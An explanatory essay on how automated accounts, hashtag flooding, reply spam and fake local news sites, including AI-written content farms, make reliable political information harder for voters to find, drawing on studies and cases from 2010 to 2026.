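# Information pollution by automated accounts: how fake articles and spam links make it harder for voters to find reliable political information

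## Automated accounts and how voters find political information

Information pollution is the spread of false, low-quality or irrelevant material, which lowers the average quality of the information people see and makes reliable information harder to find. During elections, social media accounts run by software are a cheap source of it. These accounts post links, repeat slogans, inflate follower counts and fill the replies under other people's posts. Researchers have studied their use in political campaigns since 2010.

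Suppose a voter is deciding whether to support a candidate for her county board, so she looks up the name on a search engine and then on a social media app. She finds two reports from the local newspaper and the candidate's own page. She also finds a dozen posts repeating the same sentence about a bribe, several replies linking to a "voter guide" that is actually an online shop, and a story about an arrest that never happened, published under the name of a newspaper that does not exist. She may well disbelieve the bribe and the arrest, and her opinion of the candidate may not change at all. But the two real reports take her longer to find, and by then she has some reason to wonder whether the local newspaper is real.

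### Bots, trolls and the accounts in between

An automated account, or bot, is a social media account whose posts, follows or likes come wholly or mostly from software. Ferrara (2019), in *Bots, elections, and social media*, uses nearly the same definition and points out that it implies nothing about the operator's intent. A troll is a person paid or organised to post under false identities, and a troll farm is a group of trolls, often with automated help. The best-known troll farm is the Internet Research Agency, a company near St Petersburg with links to the Russian government. It reportedly employed hundreds of bloggers.

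An inauthentic account hides who runs it, whether that is software, a person or both. Such an account need not be automated, since a troll can write every post by hand, and a bot that discloses that it is a bot is authentic. Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means faking grassroots support by making a few actors look like many independent people. It can be done without software, though software makes it cheaper.

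Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, traced much of the confusion in this area to the word "bot". Since the 1990s people have used it for search engine crawlers, chatbots, home computers taken over by malware, and fake people on Twitter. This broad usage explains the popular claim that bots make up half of all web traffic. The programs behind that figure are mostly crawlers and scrapers, which don't communicate with voters. Specialists have used such numbers too. In *Bad News Bots*, a TechPresident essay about fake political accounts, the communication scholars Sam Woolley and Phil Howard put bots at over 60 percent of online traffic.

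Accounts that are part person and part software are harder to classify. Researchers call them cyborgs but have not agreed on how much automation makes an account one. A campaign volunteer may schedule a week of posts with a standard tool. A broadcaster's account may publish headlines automatically while an editor checks it occasionally. In the 2017 UK general election, some people let software send political posts from their real profiles, so the posts appeared under a real person's name and history. Clickworkers, who are poorly paid to like and share posts on instruction, do a bot's job by hand and look human enough to get past spam filters.

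Gorwa and Guilbeault reported in 2018 that any human involvement in an account was enough to throw off the best academic classifiers. A published percentage of "bots" is the share of accounts that one method flagged, and it can miss cyborgs, clickworkers and trolls who pollute as much as the software does.

### The routes by which voters meet political information

A fake account can pollute what voters see only if some system shows them its posts, and each system ranks material by different signals.

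The ranked feed, the main screen of apps such as Facebook, X and TikTok, orders posts by how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or keep watching them. These predictions are based on the user's own history and other people's reactions so far. Likes, views and follower numbers are popularity signals, which are visible counts or ranks that people and ranking systems treat as a sign of public interest. Fake accounts can supply them in bulk. Trending lists are based on sudden growth in the use of a phrase, so a burst of posts within a few minutes counts for more than steady interest over a month. A hashtag page shows posts that carry the tag, newest or most popular first, and anyone can add the tag to any post. Spammers also use replies because they appear directly under posts that already have an audience.

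Search engines match the words of a query and then weigh signs of a page's standing, such as links from other sites, along with its freshness. For a time, freshness made it easy for new material to rank highly. Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2010), in *From Obscurity to Prominence in Minutes*, described how all the major search engines had begun to place "real-time" results from Twitter, blogs and news sites on their first page within minutes of their appearance. They argued that this let fabrications and unverified claims reach a first page they would not otherwise have reached. A chatbot composes one answer from patterns in its training text and, when it searches the web, from the pages that the search returns, so the user gets the outcome of a ranking without seeing what else was on the list.

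A 2026 survey gives a rough idea of how many Americans use each route. Pew Research Center questioned 10,247 adults between 9 and 15 November for *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026). According to a local news report on the findings, *TV led for older adults following midterm results* (2026), 29% named television as their main source for the results, 20% news websites and apps, 16% social media, 14% search engines and 1% chatbots. Among people aged 65 and over, 58% relied mainly on television and 5% on social media, compared with 7% and 27% of those under 30. Another 20% of the under-30s relied mainly on search.

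In the same survey, 91% of people who relied mainly on search engines had gone looking for the results, while 62% of those who relied mainly on social media had come across them by chance. This difference matters for pollution because people who search have a question in mind and can leave a page that doesn't answer it, while what people learn from scrolling a feed depends almost entirely on what the ranking system shows them next. Scrolling has also become more common. The share of US adults who told Pew Research Center (2026) that they mostly got news because they were looking for it fell from 60% in 2019 to 50% in December 2025. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) reports that 39% of under-30s regularly get news there, up from 9% in 2020.

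Election results are among the easiest political facts to learn, since every outlet reports them at once. Information about candidates is closer to what a voter in the county board race needs, but the figures on how people find it are less reliable. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, the newsletter caucusai reported a May 2026 survey by the polling firm Change Research of 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters. It found that 68% thought they were likely to use news articles to learn about candidates, and 15% planned to ask chatbots for political information. These are stated intentions from people recruited through online adverts and text messages, so they probably deserve less weight than Pew Research Center's figures. The newsletter also expected a much larger group to see AI-written election information without asking for it, in the summaries above ordinary search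 results. For information about how to vote, Pew's *Americans’ main sources of information on various topics are diverse* lists news media as the most common main source at 37%, with government sources at 21% and social media at 14%.

Most Americans do not rely mainly on the channels that fake accounts can reach most easily, but a large minority do, and that minority is young. In the November survey, however, 36% of adults said they found it hard to tell which election information was true, and this share hardly varied with age (35% to 38%). These answers are self-reported, and bots are only one possible cause of the difficulty.

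### Pollution and persuasion

Pollution by automated accounts makes reliable political information harder for voters to find and lowers their trust in what they do find. Most public worry about bots concerns persuasion, but a polluting post only has to take up room, whereas a persuasive one has to reach a reader and convince them. *Bots and Computational Propaganda* (2020), a review chapter, describes a class of spambots built to create noise, with an example from online discussion of Italian politics. In *Bad News Bots*, Woolley and Howard described political groups jamming the news feeds of activists and opponents. They argued that bots undermine people's confidence in their sources because automated posts are hard to tell from a friend's.

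Junk makes genuine reports harder to find even for a voter who believes none of it. Suppose she meets n items about her candidate in random order, that g of them are genuine, and that she recognises a genuine report once she opens it. On average she must open (n + 1)/(g + 1) items to reach the first genuine one. With four genuine reports and four pieces of junk, that is 9/5, or 1.8 items. With 32 more pieces of junk, it is 41/5, or 8.2, although the four genuine reports are still there and as accurate as before. If she cannot tell genuine from fake even after opening an item, the added junk instead lowers her reasonable confidence in any one item, genuine or fake, from a half to a tenth.

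Real systems rank items rather than showing them in random order. If a ranking system detects junk, it can place all of it below the genuine reports, and the extra 32 items then make no difference to her. If fake popularity signals distort the ranking, the junk can appear at the top, and she then does worse than 8.2. The damage therefore depends less on how much junk exists than on how much of it ranks above the genuine reports.

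*Bots and Computational Propaganda* noted that few researchers had managed to tie automated accounts to election outcomes. This is a fair reason to doubt strong claims that these accounts persuade voters, but a weaker reason to doubt that they make reliable information harder to find. A voter can search longer and more suspiciously and still make the same choice, or give up searching and vote by party label. A sceptic can reply that the harm is small if it never changes anyone's vote or turnout, and that junk nobody sees does no harm. Both points seem right, so it matters how much junk voters actually see.

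Two of the harms are easy to overlook. One is artificial prominence, where prominence means how easily voters come across a candidate or claim without looking for it. Fake followers and likes can make a minor candidate much more prominent without a single false statement about policy, which leaves fact-checkers with nothing to correct. The other is discounting, which means giving a message less weight because it might come from a fake source. It affects even material that no bot ever touched, such as a video of a real event, so counting fake posts does not measure it.

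### From copied posts to cheap original ones

The first well-documented political cases come from the United States in 2010. Before a special election for a Massachusetts Senate seat, a small network of automated accounts ran a smear campaign on Twitter against one of the candidates. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) describes a public web service that researchers built before that autumn's midterms. It tracked political memes on Twitter to help catch campaigns that were made to look spontaneous but came from a single person or organisation. In Russia in 2011, a bot campaign clogged the hashtags that activists were using to discuss the election on Twitter.

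Ferrara gathered 20.7 million tweets about the US presidential election, posted by nearly 2.8 million users between 16 September and 21 October 2016. Testing every account was impossible, so Ferrara ran the 50,000 most active through Botometer, a classifier from Indiana University. It flagged 7,183 of them, nearly 15%, as likely bots. Those accounts had posted about 2.3 million tweets, roughly one in nine of all those collected. The 15% figure applies only to the busiest 2% of users, not to Twitter as a whole. People replied to other people much more than to bots, but they retweeted bots about as often as they retweeted each other, so real users could spread junk that bots had posted. There is less evidence about the Brexit referendum of the same year, though Gorwa and Guilbeault cite work suggesting that there may have been substantial bot activity on Twitter before the vote.

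Low-cost operations in this period relied on repetition. A bot could post thousands of times a day, but only text that its operator had written or that it copied from others. Troll farms could produce varied and plausible posts, but they had to pay people to write them. *Bad News Bots*, by Woolley and Howard, lists identical wording from several accounts as a warning sign.

Language models, which became widely available to the public from late 2022, remove most of that trade-off. *TeleTwin* (2026), a paper on detecting influence campaigns on the messaging service Telegram, notes that every message in a campaign can now be a separate paraphrase, or a translation into another language, at no extra cost. The voter in the county board race can no longer spot a dozen planted posts about a bribe by a sentence they share, so they look like posts from a dozen people who heard the same thing. A filter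 that removes duplicates finds none, and searching for a suspicious sentence, which used to expose a copied campaign in seconds, turns up a single account. People are still involved. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes campaigns that work like cyborg accounts but with software that writes far better, drafting large amounts of material for human operators to select, edit and post.

A comparison of election posts from 2016 and 2024 is weaker evidence than it first appears that AI has already transformed online discussion of elections. In *Amplification to Synthesis*, Cho and Yoon (2026) compared posts from about seven hours around one presidential debate in each year. They grouped posts on the same subject and measured their overlap in wording with the Jaccard score, the number of words two posts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The average fell from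 0.99 to 0.27. But the 2016 set consists of 1,063 tweets from known Russian trolls, and the near-perfect overlap comes largely from retweets of the same text, such as a joke about a public library that appeared under fifteen accounts. The 2024 set holds 132,923 election posts of every kind, almost none of them retweets, probably because of how another team collected the data. One of its largest groups concerns Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, which thousands of ordinary people and newsrooms would have described in their own words. Cho and Yoon do not attribute the change to AI. The 2016 data are good evidence of how much the Russian operation copied, but the 2024 data cannot show how much such copying has declined.

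Paraphrasing hides a campaign's shared wording, but its accounts may still post within seconds of each other or keep linking to the same obscure site, and several detection methods already look for such patterns. Operators can adapt, for instance by having a person choose when each post goes out, but that restores some of the labour cost that the language model removed.

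## How junk posts crowd reliable ones out of feeds, hashtags and replies

Flooding means posting so much that other messages drop out of sight. It works because people read only a small part of what a platform could show them, so junk posts can hide a reliable one without anyone deleting it.

Suppose the voter in the county board race opens a hashtag about the election where one post in five is reliable, and she reads ten posts at random. The chance that she misses every reliable post is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Bots then add three junk posts for every post by a person. The reliable posts are still there, but they now make up 5% of the total, and the chance that she misses all of them rises to 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. She would have to read about 44 posts to bring that chance back down to 11%.

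A hashtag page that lists the newest posts first fits this picture fairly well, since a reader who arrives at an arbitrary moment sees whatever people and bots have just posted. A ranked feed fits it less well, because ranking can move junk up or down.

Reading a post also takes much less time than checking it. Philosophers use the term epistemic flooding for an environment that continually gives people more information than they can diligently process. A feed full of honest news can fit this description. But fake stories do more damage there, because even a careful reader with time to check three claims a day will leave most unchecked. If she spends that time on a fake story about an arrest, she has none left to check a report of a bribe.

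### How the SimSoM model works

What people see in their feeds depends partly on whom they follow and how others react to posts. Flooding real voters with junk to measure the damage would be unethical, and platforms share little data with researchers. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) therefore used a simulation called SimSoM in *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*.

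The simulated platform broadly resembles X, Instagram or Mastodon, with accounts that follow other accounts. Each account has a feed of the 15 latest messages that the accounts it follows have posted or reshared. When an account becomes active, it posts something new half the time and reshares a message from its feed the other half. The message then appears in its followers' feeds and pushes out the oldest one. People scroll through roughly 15 posts in one session on a mobile app, and the results held up when the researchers changed the feed length.

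Each message has a quality and an appeal, both numbers between 0 and 1. Quality represents traits such as accuracy and originality, and appeal represents how tempting the message is to share. Genuine accounts post messages whose quality is usually high (about 0.9 on average) and whose appeal is usually low (about 0.17), and the two values are independent.

An account that reshares picks a message with probability proportional to the product of three numbers:

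- the message's appeal
- its engagement, which is the number of times the accounts this user follows have shared it
- its recency, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly

This product does not include quality, so a message with appeal 0.2 that three friends have shared is as likely to spread as an equally recent one with appeal 0.6 that one friend has shared, whether or not either is true. This assumption is strong but defensible. Truong and colleagues accept that people prefer accurate posts, but assume that laziness and eye-catching content interfere with that preference when they share.

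The researchers then added one inauthentic account for every 20 genuine ones. These accounts post only messages of zero quality, which could represent anything from malware to links to fabricated news. Three settings control what they do. Infiltration is the chance that any given genuine account follows any given inauthentic one and so receives its posts directly. Flooding is how many times more exposure junk gets than genuine messages, from 1 to 32, and it covers both high-volume posting and fake engagement. Deception is the chance that a junk message has the maximum appeal of 1.

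### What happened on a network of 10,000 accounts

Truong and colleagues took the genuine accounts from a real follower network of 10,006 Twitter accounts, part of a larger network, from June 2017. These accounts had about 1.8 million follow links between them, or roughly 180 per account. They ran the simulation until the average quality of messages in genuine users' feeds settled, then compared that average with the average in the same network without inauthentic accounts.

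| Infiltration | Flooding | Deception | Average quality, with no inauthentic accounts = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | under 50% |
| 1% | 32 times | none | under 70% |
| 1% | none | maximum | about 70% |
| 1% | 32 times | maximum | a little under 70% |
| 10% | 32 times | none | 40% |
| 10% | none | maximum | 40% |
| 10% | 32 times | maximum | 30% |

Infiltration did the most harm, but its effect was not fully separated from those of flooding and deception. The tests of those two tactics already included 1% infiltration, because otherwise nobody would have seen the junk. Infiltration therefore caused some of the fall to 70% as well.

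The percentages are also easy to misread, because even 10% infiltration means a platform is in very bad shape. The network had about 500 inauthentic accounts, so at 10% infiltration the average user followed about 50 of them alongside 180 genuine accounts, which means more than a fifth of the accounts they followed were fake. At 1% infiltration, the average user followed five inauthentic accounts.

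The model's rules suggest why followers matter more than volume or appeal. Once someone follows an inauthentic account, its messages go straight into their feed and lower the feed's quality even if nobody reshares them. Extra appeal helps a message only after it reaches a feed, and stops helping once the message would probably be reshared anyway. Infiltration also produces engagement because inauthentic accounts follow and reshare one another. Someone who follows several of them receives the same junk from several apparent friends, and each copy raises the chance that they will reshare it.

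Junk also gained more viewers from each extra reshare. When reshares grew tenfold, the number of accounts that saw a message grew three- or fourfold for genuine messages and about sixfold for junk. Researchers studying real platforms can usually count only reshares, and in the simulation counting reshares understated views by a factor of about ten.

Truong and colleagues found that, at 10% infiltration, average quality was significantly higher when inauthentic accounts targeted popular accounts than when their followers were random, even though one reshare from a popular account reaches thousands of people. Each inauthentic account had the same average number of followers in both cases. When popular accounts were targeted, the junk piled up in their feeds, where it competed with other junk for the same 15 places, and most other users saw less of it. Targeting liberals, conservatives or people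 who already shared a lot of misinformation also did less harm than spreading the accounts widely.

This average can be misleading for an election. The users the operator targeted had worse feeds, and the improvement came from everyone else. Someone who wants to confuse voters in one city has no reason to care about feed quality elsewhere.

### What the model leaves out

In SimSoM, messages reach people only through accounts they follow. The model has no search, hashtag pages or recommended posts from strangers, and such recommendations fill most of TikTok's main feed. On an app like TikTok, fake likes and views probably matter more than fake friends, and the ranking of the three tactics could change. The model's follow links are also fixed, so nobody unfollows or blocks an account that posts junk, which probably makes infiltration look more damaging than it is.

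All genuine users behave alike in the model, although Truong and colleagues note that American conservatives share more low-credibility content than liberals do. The 5% share of inauthentic accounts is a rough guess. Everyone in the sample had shared at least ten links to news sources, including at least one to a low-quality source, so these users were more politically active and more exposed to junk than the average voter.

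The researchers point out that their simulated junk spread much as false stories had spread on Twitter in earlier studies. This gives their model some support, but models with other assumptions might match the same pattern. The finding that followers matter more than volume seems more trustworthy than any of the percentages, and it applies mainly to feeds built from the accounts a user follows.

### The 2019 model and its 1% threshold

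An earlier version looks more alarming. Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) found in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* that quality fell abruptly once infiltration passed about 1%, which they described as bots getting as little as 1% of the humans in the network to follow them.

Those numbers do not apply to the 2024 model. The 2019 network was computer-generated, people reshared according to appeal alone, and a genuine message's appeal equaled its quality. Each person followed only three other people. With 10,000 people and 1,000 bots, the average person at 1% infiltration follows ten bots and three humans, so it is not surprising that quality collapses. At the same infiltration in the 2024 network, the average person follows five inauthentic accounts among about 185.

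Lou and colleagues report that a related 2017 paper was retracted after its team found an error in the analysis, so it can't serve as evidence. The paper used a model of limited attention to test whether information overload could explain why false stories on Facebook were shared as widely as true ones. In the corrected model, low-quality messages became as popular as good ones only when the researchers added bots.

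### Dominating attention and scattering it

Junk can also crowd out reliable posts by holding people's attention on one subject. Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, simulated 50 agents who gossip about one another's honesty. One agent always lies but wants a reputation for honesty. It praises itself in broadcasts to well-regarded agents and privately flatters dishonest ones so that they will speak well of it. Lying agents occasionally reveal by accident that they are lying, so the others have some evidence of who is dishonest.

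When the ordinary agents preferred to talk about whomever they had already heard most about, the liar became the main topic of conversation. In networks where most agents know a few neighbours and short chains connect everyone, it often ended with a reputation above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its true honesty was 0. When the agents chose their topics at random, the liar's reputation fell to about 0.1 in two of the three types of network and to about 0.2 in the third. Agents who had learned nothing would have kept their rating of the liar at 0.5, so random topics still gave them enough information to recognise that it was dishonest.

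Kainz and colleagues conclude that people can protect themselves simply by varying the topics they follow, but they have not tested this on people. The liar in their simulation started no more conversations than anyone else, so the simulation is about concentrated attention and gives little evidence about the effect of volume. Varying topics would also not help someone who needs one particular fact, such as where a polling station has moved to, and finds the hashtag full of junk.

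Distracting people can be a political tactic, even when the distracting posts aren't false. *Asymmetric flooding as a tool for foreign influence on social media* describes how the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm, used Twitter in 2016. Its left-leaning accounts posted large amounts of entertainment content and moved away from politics late in the US presidential campaign, while its conservative accounts posted more about politics. The likely aim was to lower left-leaning users' attention to the election and raise conservatives' attention to it.

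### Flooded hashtags in Syria and Russia

Accounts without followers can still reach readers by flooding a hashtag. In April 2011, during the Syrian government's crackdown on protests, people who followed the #Syria hashtag for news began to see old football results. A post on Global Voices, a website for bloggers around the world, identified at least seven accounts that were posting from fixed lists. Four of them posted every two minutes, one every three and one every five, so these six alone produced about 150 posts an hour. Much of the material was harmless in itself, such as photographs of Syria, league results going back to 2003 and links to television comedies. Two accounts were more openly political, one posting pro-government news and the other threatening supporters of the protests.

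The post blamed the Syrian government, based on circumstantial evidence. By 19 April, after many users had complained, Twitter had stopped showing the accounts' posts under the hashtag. The accounts stayed up, and their followers could still read them. This response suited the problem because the accounts did most of their damage on the shared hashtag page and very little among their own followers.

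Far more junk posts appeared around Russia's parliamentary election in December 2011. Protesters in Moscow used hashtags such as the name of Triumphal Square. *How to Stop a Twitter Revolution*, an ABC News report (Ferran, 2011), described a young Muscovite who searches that hashtag to learn where people are gathering and how many police are there, but finds hundreds of unrelated or pro-government messages.

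Thomas, Grier and Paxson had access to Twitter's records of the attack for *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*. On 5 and 6 December, 25,860 fake accounts sent 440,793 tweets to 20 hashtags, while the 20,986 genuine accounts in the same discussions sent 876,774. The researchers call this tactic message dilution, in which automated accounts post conflicting or incomprehensible material under a hashtag that real people are using. Most of what the fake accounts posted on the second day was gibberish mixed with partisan jeers.

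Overall that is about one bot tweet for every two genuine ones. In the earlier example, this ratio would raise the voter's chance of missing every reliable post from 11% to about 24%. But the bot tweets came in bursts. At the peak the bots sent 1,846 a minute, enough to replace a page of 15 newest-first results about twice every second, so anyone looking then would have seen almost nothing but bot tweets.

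The accounts had few genuine followers. The median bot had 122 followers, 85% of whom were other accounts in the attack. In SimSoM such accounts would do little harm, because their messages would reach almost no real users. On Twitter they reached the protesters' audience through a hashtag, without needing followers of their own.

Twitter's search ranking reduced the damage. Search had a newest-first mode and a default mode that favoured popular tweets and accounts close to the searcher's own network. The default results contained 53% fewer bot tweets, and the top five contained 64% fewer. People ran about 1.1 million searches on the attacked hashtags in the default mode and 233,000 in the newest-first mode, so most searchers had some protection. But people who wanted the latest news about a demonstration had the most reason to use the newest-first mode, which protected them less.

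The attackers were never identified, but the flood seems to have been cheap to organise. Thomas and colleagues traced the accounts to a pool of about 975,000 fake accounts with similar registration patterns, most of them unused, and concluded that the attackers had probably bought theirs from a business that sells accounts in bulk to spammers. Only 1% of the bots' logins came from Russia, compared with 56% of logins by genuine users in the discussion. This is weak evidence of who was responsible, because the attackers were using compromised computers all over the world.

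*Dissecting a Social Botnet* (Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald, 2016) examines a Syrian botnet of 130 connected accounts that was active for 35 weeks in 2012. Most of the accounts were "core bots", which averaged about 1,600 tweets a week each, or one every six minutes. About half of these were retweets of other bots in the group. One account mostly posted news headlines, around 2,400 a week, for the others to retweet. The number of active core bots grew from two in the first week to 64 in the twenty-eighth, when the median core bot sent 5,733 tweets.

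If all 64 posted at about that rate, they produced some 52,000 tweets a day. The researchers collected between 150,000 and 500,000 tweets about Syria a day, so at its peak the group may have written roughly a tenth to a third of them. Twitter did not suspend the group until five weeks later.

Verkamp and Gupta, in *Five Incidents, One Theme*, compared spam attacks on political hashtags in 2011 and 2012, two related to China and one each in Syria, Russia and Mexico. They found that the spam varied too much to support many general conclusions, but that the attacks all used accounts created in blocks with automatically generated usernames.

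### China in 2022: a flood that may have been an accident

On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi killed several people who were locked in under China's COVID-19 rules. Protests spread to several cities, and people who searched Twitter for the cities' Chinese names found mostly adult images and advertisements for escort services. Some observers accused the Chinese government of drowning out news of the protests with irrelevant spam, a tactic it is known to use (Michigan Public, 2022).

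Alex Stamos, then director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of online platforms, at first thought the spam looked like an intentional attack. By the end of that week he was less sure, according to Semafor's article *Twitter's Chinese sex bots may just be sex bots*. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias*, his colleague David Thiel agreed that the spam had buried news of the protests, but argued that it was ordinary commercial spam and that the apparent surge was largely an illusion.

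Thiel's main point concerns how researchers collect data. Platforms take days to find and delete spam. Anyone who searches today for the past week's posts therefore finds a lot of spam from yesterday and little from last Monday, because moderators have already removed the older posts. Spam always seems to have just increased. Thiel's team tested this by searching for the names of 39 Chinese cities several times:

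- A search begun on 29 November showed a sharp rise on the 27th and 28th, with a peak of about 70,000 tweets.
- When the team repeated the search on 8 December, the peak on the 28th had shrunk by almost half. What remained was mostly a rise on the 27th that matched genuine discussion of the protests.
- A two-week search showed that the spam was already common before the fire, and that there had been a lull just before the protests grew.
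- A search on 4 December showed even more spam than during the protests, which had largely ended by then.

The last two results are hard to explain as part of a campaign aimed at the protests. Thiel also argued that a government would have flooded the protest hashtags, which drew only 48,603 tweets, rather than city names. That argument seems weaker, since many people searched for news by city name. The evidence favours commercial spam, although it does not rule out that someone added to it on purpose.

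The motive made no difference to people searching. The spam appeared under Twitter's "Top" tab as well as "Latest", so the kind of ranking that had helped in Russia in 2011 gave less protection here. Thiel suspected that recent staff cuts at Twitter were part of the reason. The case also suggests that other counts of political spam may be misleading. Researchers who gather posts long after an event will probably undercount the spam, and those who compare last week with the week before may see a surge that never happened.

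### Spam in the replies

Bots can also reach people without having followers of their own, by replying to posts that already have an audience. If enough bots reply to a party leader, they push down the genuine replies, including any that correct a false claim in the leader's post.

In Brazil, automated accounts seem to have shifted heavily towards posting replies. Bal and Pacheco (2025), in *Echoes of Automation*, studied more than 315 million tweets about Brazilian politics from August 2018 to June 2022. They scored accounts with BotometerLite, a relative of the classifier Ferrara used on the 2016 US election, and compared several cut-off points. Among accounts scoring at least 0.9 out of 1, replies rose from about 25% of posts to nearly 80% after the 2018 presidential election. Among human accounts, the share stayed between 20% and 40%.

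The 80% figure describes how bots divided their own posts, not the share of replies seen by Brazilians that bots wrote. The pattern is strongest at the strictest cut-off, while accounts at the lower cut-offs relied more on retweets. BotometerLite can miss bots that imitate people well, and the accounts most certain to be bots may be the crudest. The shift still fits the idea that operators look for places that already have an audience.

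*Bot-like activity targets Canadian political parties and their leaders ahead of election* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes a more recent case. The lab collected 3,507 posts that four Canadian parties and their leaders made on X from 1 January to 17 April 2025, shortly before the federal election. The posts had received 4.2 million reposts, replies and quotes, and the lab collected 2.4 million of these, from 329,598 accounts. It ranked the accounts by signs of bot-like activity, such as very fast responses and large numbers of replies, and chose 150 for closer study. Sixty-five of the 150 had been created that year.

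Many of the accounts repeatedly replied with the same images. One posted a right-wing campaign group's graphic about the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, at least 40 times in 12 days. In general, the accounts reused other people's material instead of making their own. Accounts that targeted the Liberals outnumbered those that targeted the Conservatives by about four to one. DFRLab found no clear signs that the accounts were coordinated, and it warned that the 150 accounts probably included some very active humans.

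The lab deliberately picked out the most suspicious of the 330,000 accounts, so there may have been more bots than the 150 it identified. It did not report what share of the replies came from these bots or measure how X ordered the replies, so its report shows that reply spam happened but not how hard it made genuine replies to find.

### When real people do the crowding

Studies that look for bots can miss floods of posts from human users. *It is not all automated and false* (Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues, 2026) examined attempts to suppress the #MahsaAmini movement on Persian-language Twitter. The movement began in September 2022 after a 22-year-old woman died in the custody of Iran's morality police. The researchers collected tweets from the first two months that received more than 1,000 likes in a day, and identified 1,388 users who supported the government. They read and coded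 all 6,170 of these users' tweets by hand.

About 84% of the accounts were probably not part of a coordinated inauthentic campaign, and only 4% were fake. Incivility was the most common tactic, at almost 40% of cases, and false information and conspiracy theories made up 8.4% each. More than half of the tweets tried to change the subject, for example from police violence to the conduct of protesters or of Western governments. Some described everyday life as normal, and so resembled the harmless photographs and football scores in Syria.

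The researchers judged most accounts to be uncoordinated, but they also saw ordinary users copy popular tweets from prominent supporters word for word. They thought someone had probably organised much of the activity without automating it. Some posts shared a theme but not their wording, a pattern the researchers call "idea astroturfing", which software that looks for duplicates would miss.

The study's sample limits what it can show about bots. It includes only tweets that got more than 1,000 likes in a day, but bots can fill a hashtag with junk without getting any likes. The Persian hashtag drew over 202 million tweets in those two months, and the researchers collected 78,088. Their results are good evidence that the government's most visible defenders were mainly real people, but the other 200 million tweets could have contained a great deal of automated junk or very little.

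## Fake articles and the accounts that spread links to them

The football scores and gibberish that filled hashtags in Syria and Russia got in the way of news, but few readers would have mistaken them for it. A fake article looks like the news a voter is searching for. It can also stay online longer than the posts that flood a hashtag, because it remains on its own website after a platform deletes the accounts that linked to it.

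The arrest story that the voter in the county board race came across starts with someone registering a web address in the name of a local newspaper that does not exist. They fill the site with routine news and add the invented arrest. Automated accounts post the link within seconds and others repeat it, so the story seems to be attracting interest. A few of them put the link in replies to a local radio host with 40,000 followers. The host shares it, as do some listeners, and the voter sees it in a post from someone she knows.

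### Sites that imitate newspapers

By 2016, people were both imitating real news outlets and inventing fake ones. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017), Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues compiled a list of 120 low-credibility sources, websites that fact-checkers or news-rating groups identify as routinely publishing false or misleading stories. One used ABC News's web address with an extra ending. Another called itself the Denver Guardian, although Denver had no newspaper of that name.

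Later operations do the same on a larger scale. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* (2026) describes a Russian network that builds websites to mimic well-known outlets, films actors posing as whistle-blowers and uses anonymous influencers to spread the stories. Michigan Public's *This is what Russian propaganda looks like in 2024* (2024) reported that 167 websites posing as independent local news publishers in the United States were connected to a former Florida deputy sheriff who now lives in Moscow. Local newspaper names are easy to fake because few people know every newspaper in the next county or state.

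Fake local papers also come from outside Russia, and they serve more than one party. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR on sites of unknown origin in key House races. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ten sites each promote one Democrat. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, says it covers Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories are about the candidate Sean McCann. For each of the ten candidates, a second site publishes opinion articles urging people to vote for them. The ten sites are among 37 that the security firm VisionHeight identified as a group. Several organisations that NPR contacted denied involvement or did not reply.

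Even if every policy statement in the Beacon were accurate, the site would still mislead readers, because someone who finds 16 articles about McCann in what looks like a local newspaper will reasonably conclude that local journalists thought he was worth covering.

### Political motives and advertising income

Some fake articles are published to influence voters and others to earn advertising money, and readers often cannot tell which is which. The owner of an advertising site earns nothing until someone opens the page, so the headline has to attract clicks, but it doesn't matter which candidate the story harms. A political operator gets much of the benefit from people who only see the headline, and can afford to run the site at a loss.

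Language models have made both kinds of site cheaper to fill. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, uses the term "AI content farm" for sites that churn out machine-written and often inaccurate news for advertising income or propaganda. To count as one, a site must meet four conditions:

- a substantial part of its content comes from AI
- it publishes this material without significant human oversight
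- an average reader could assume that journalists wrote it
- it does not clearly disclose the use of AI

*Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues at NewsGuard, explains that many of these sites depend for income on programmatic advertising, in which software places ads without regard to the quality of the page. Well-known brands therefore help fund sites they have never heard of.

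Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* reports that NewsGuard's analysts had found 49 such sites in seven languages by April 2023. By 17 March 2026, Sadeghi and colleagues had found 3,006 in 16 languages. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the number had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. Doubling to 3,000 in a year means adding only about 125 a month on average. Either people are now creating these sites much faster or a new automatic detector, which NewsGuard built with the company Pangram Labs, is finding sites that human analysts had missed, and probably both are happening.

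Other counts are much higher. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports more than 15,000 in French alone. NewsGuard's figure is best read as a minimum, because its conditions are strict and one of its main clues, a chatbot's error message left in the text, exposes only careless operators. Neither count measures readers. A site that nobody visits doesn't reach voters directly, but search engines and chatbots may still pick up its contents, as critics fear with the pro-Russian Pravda network.

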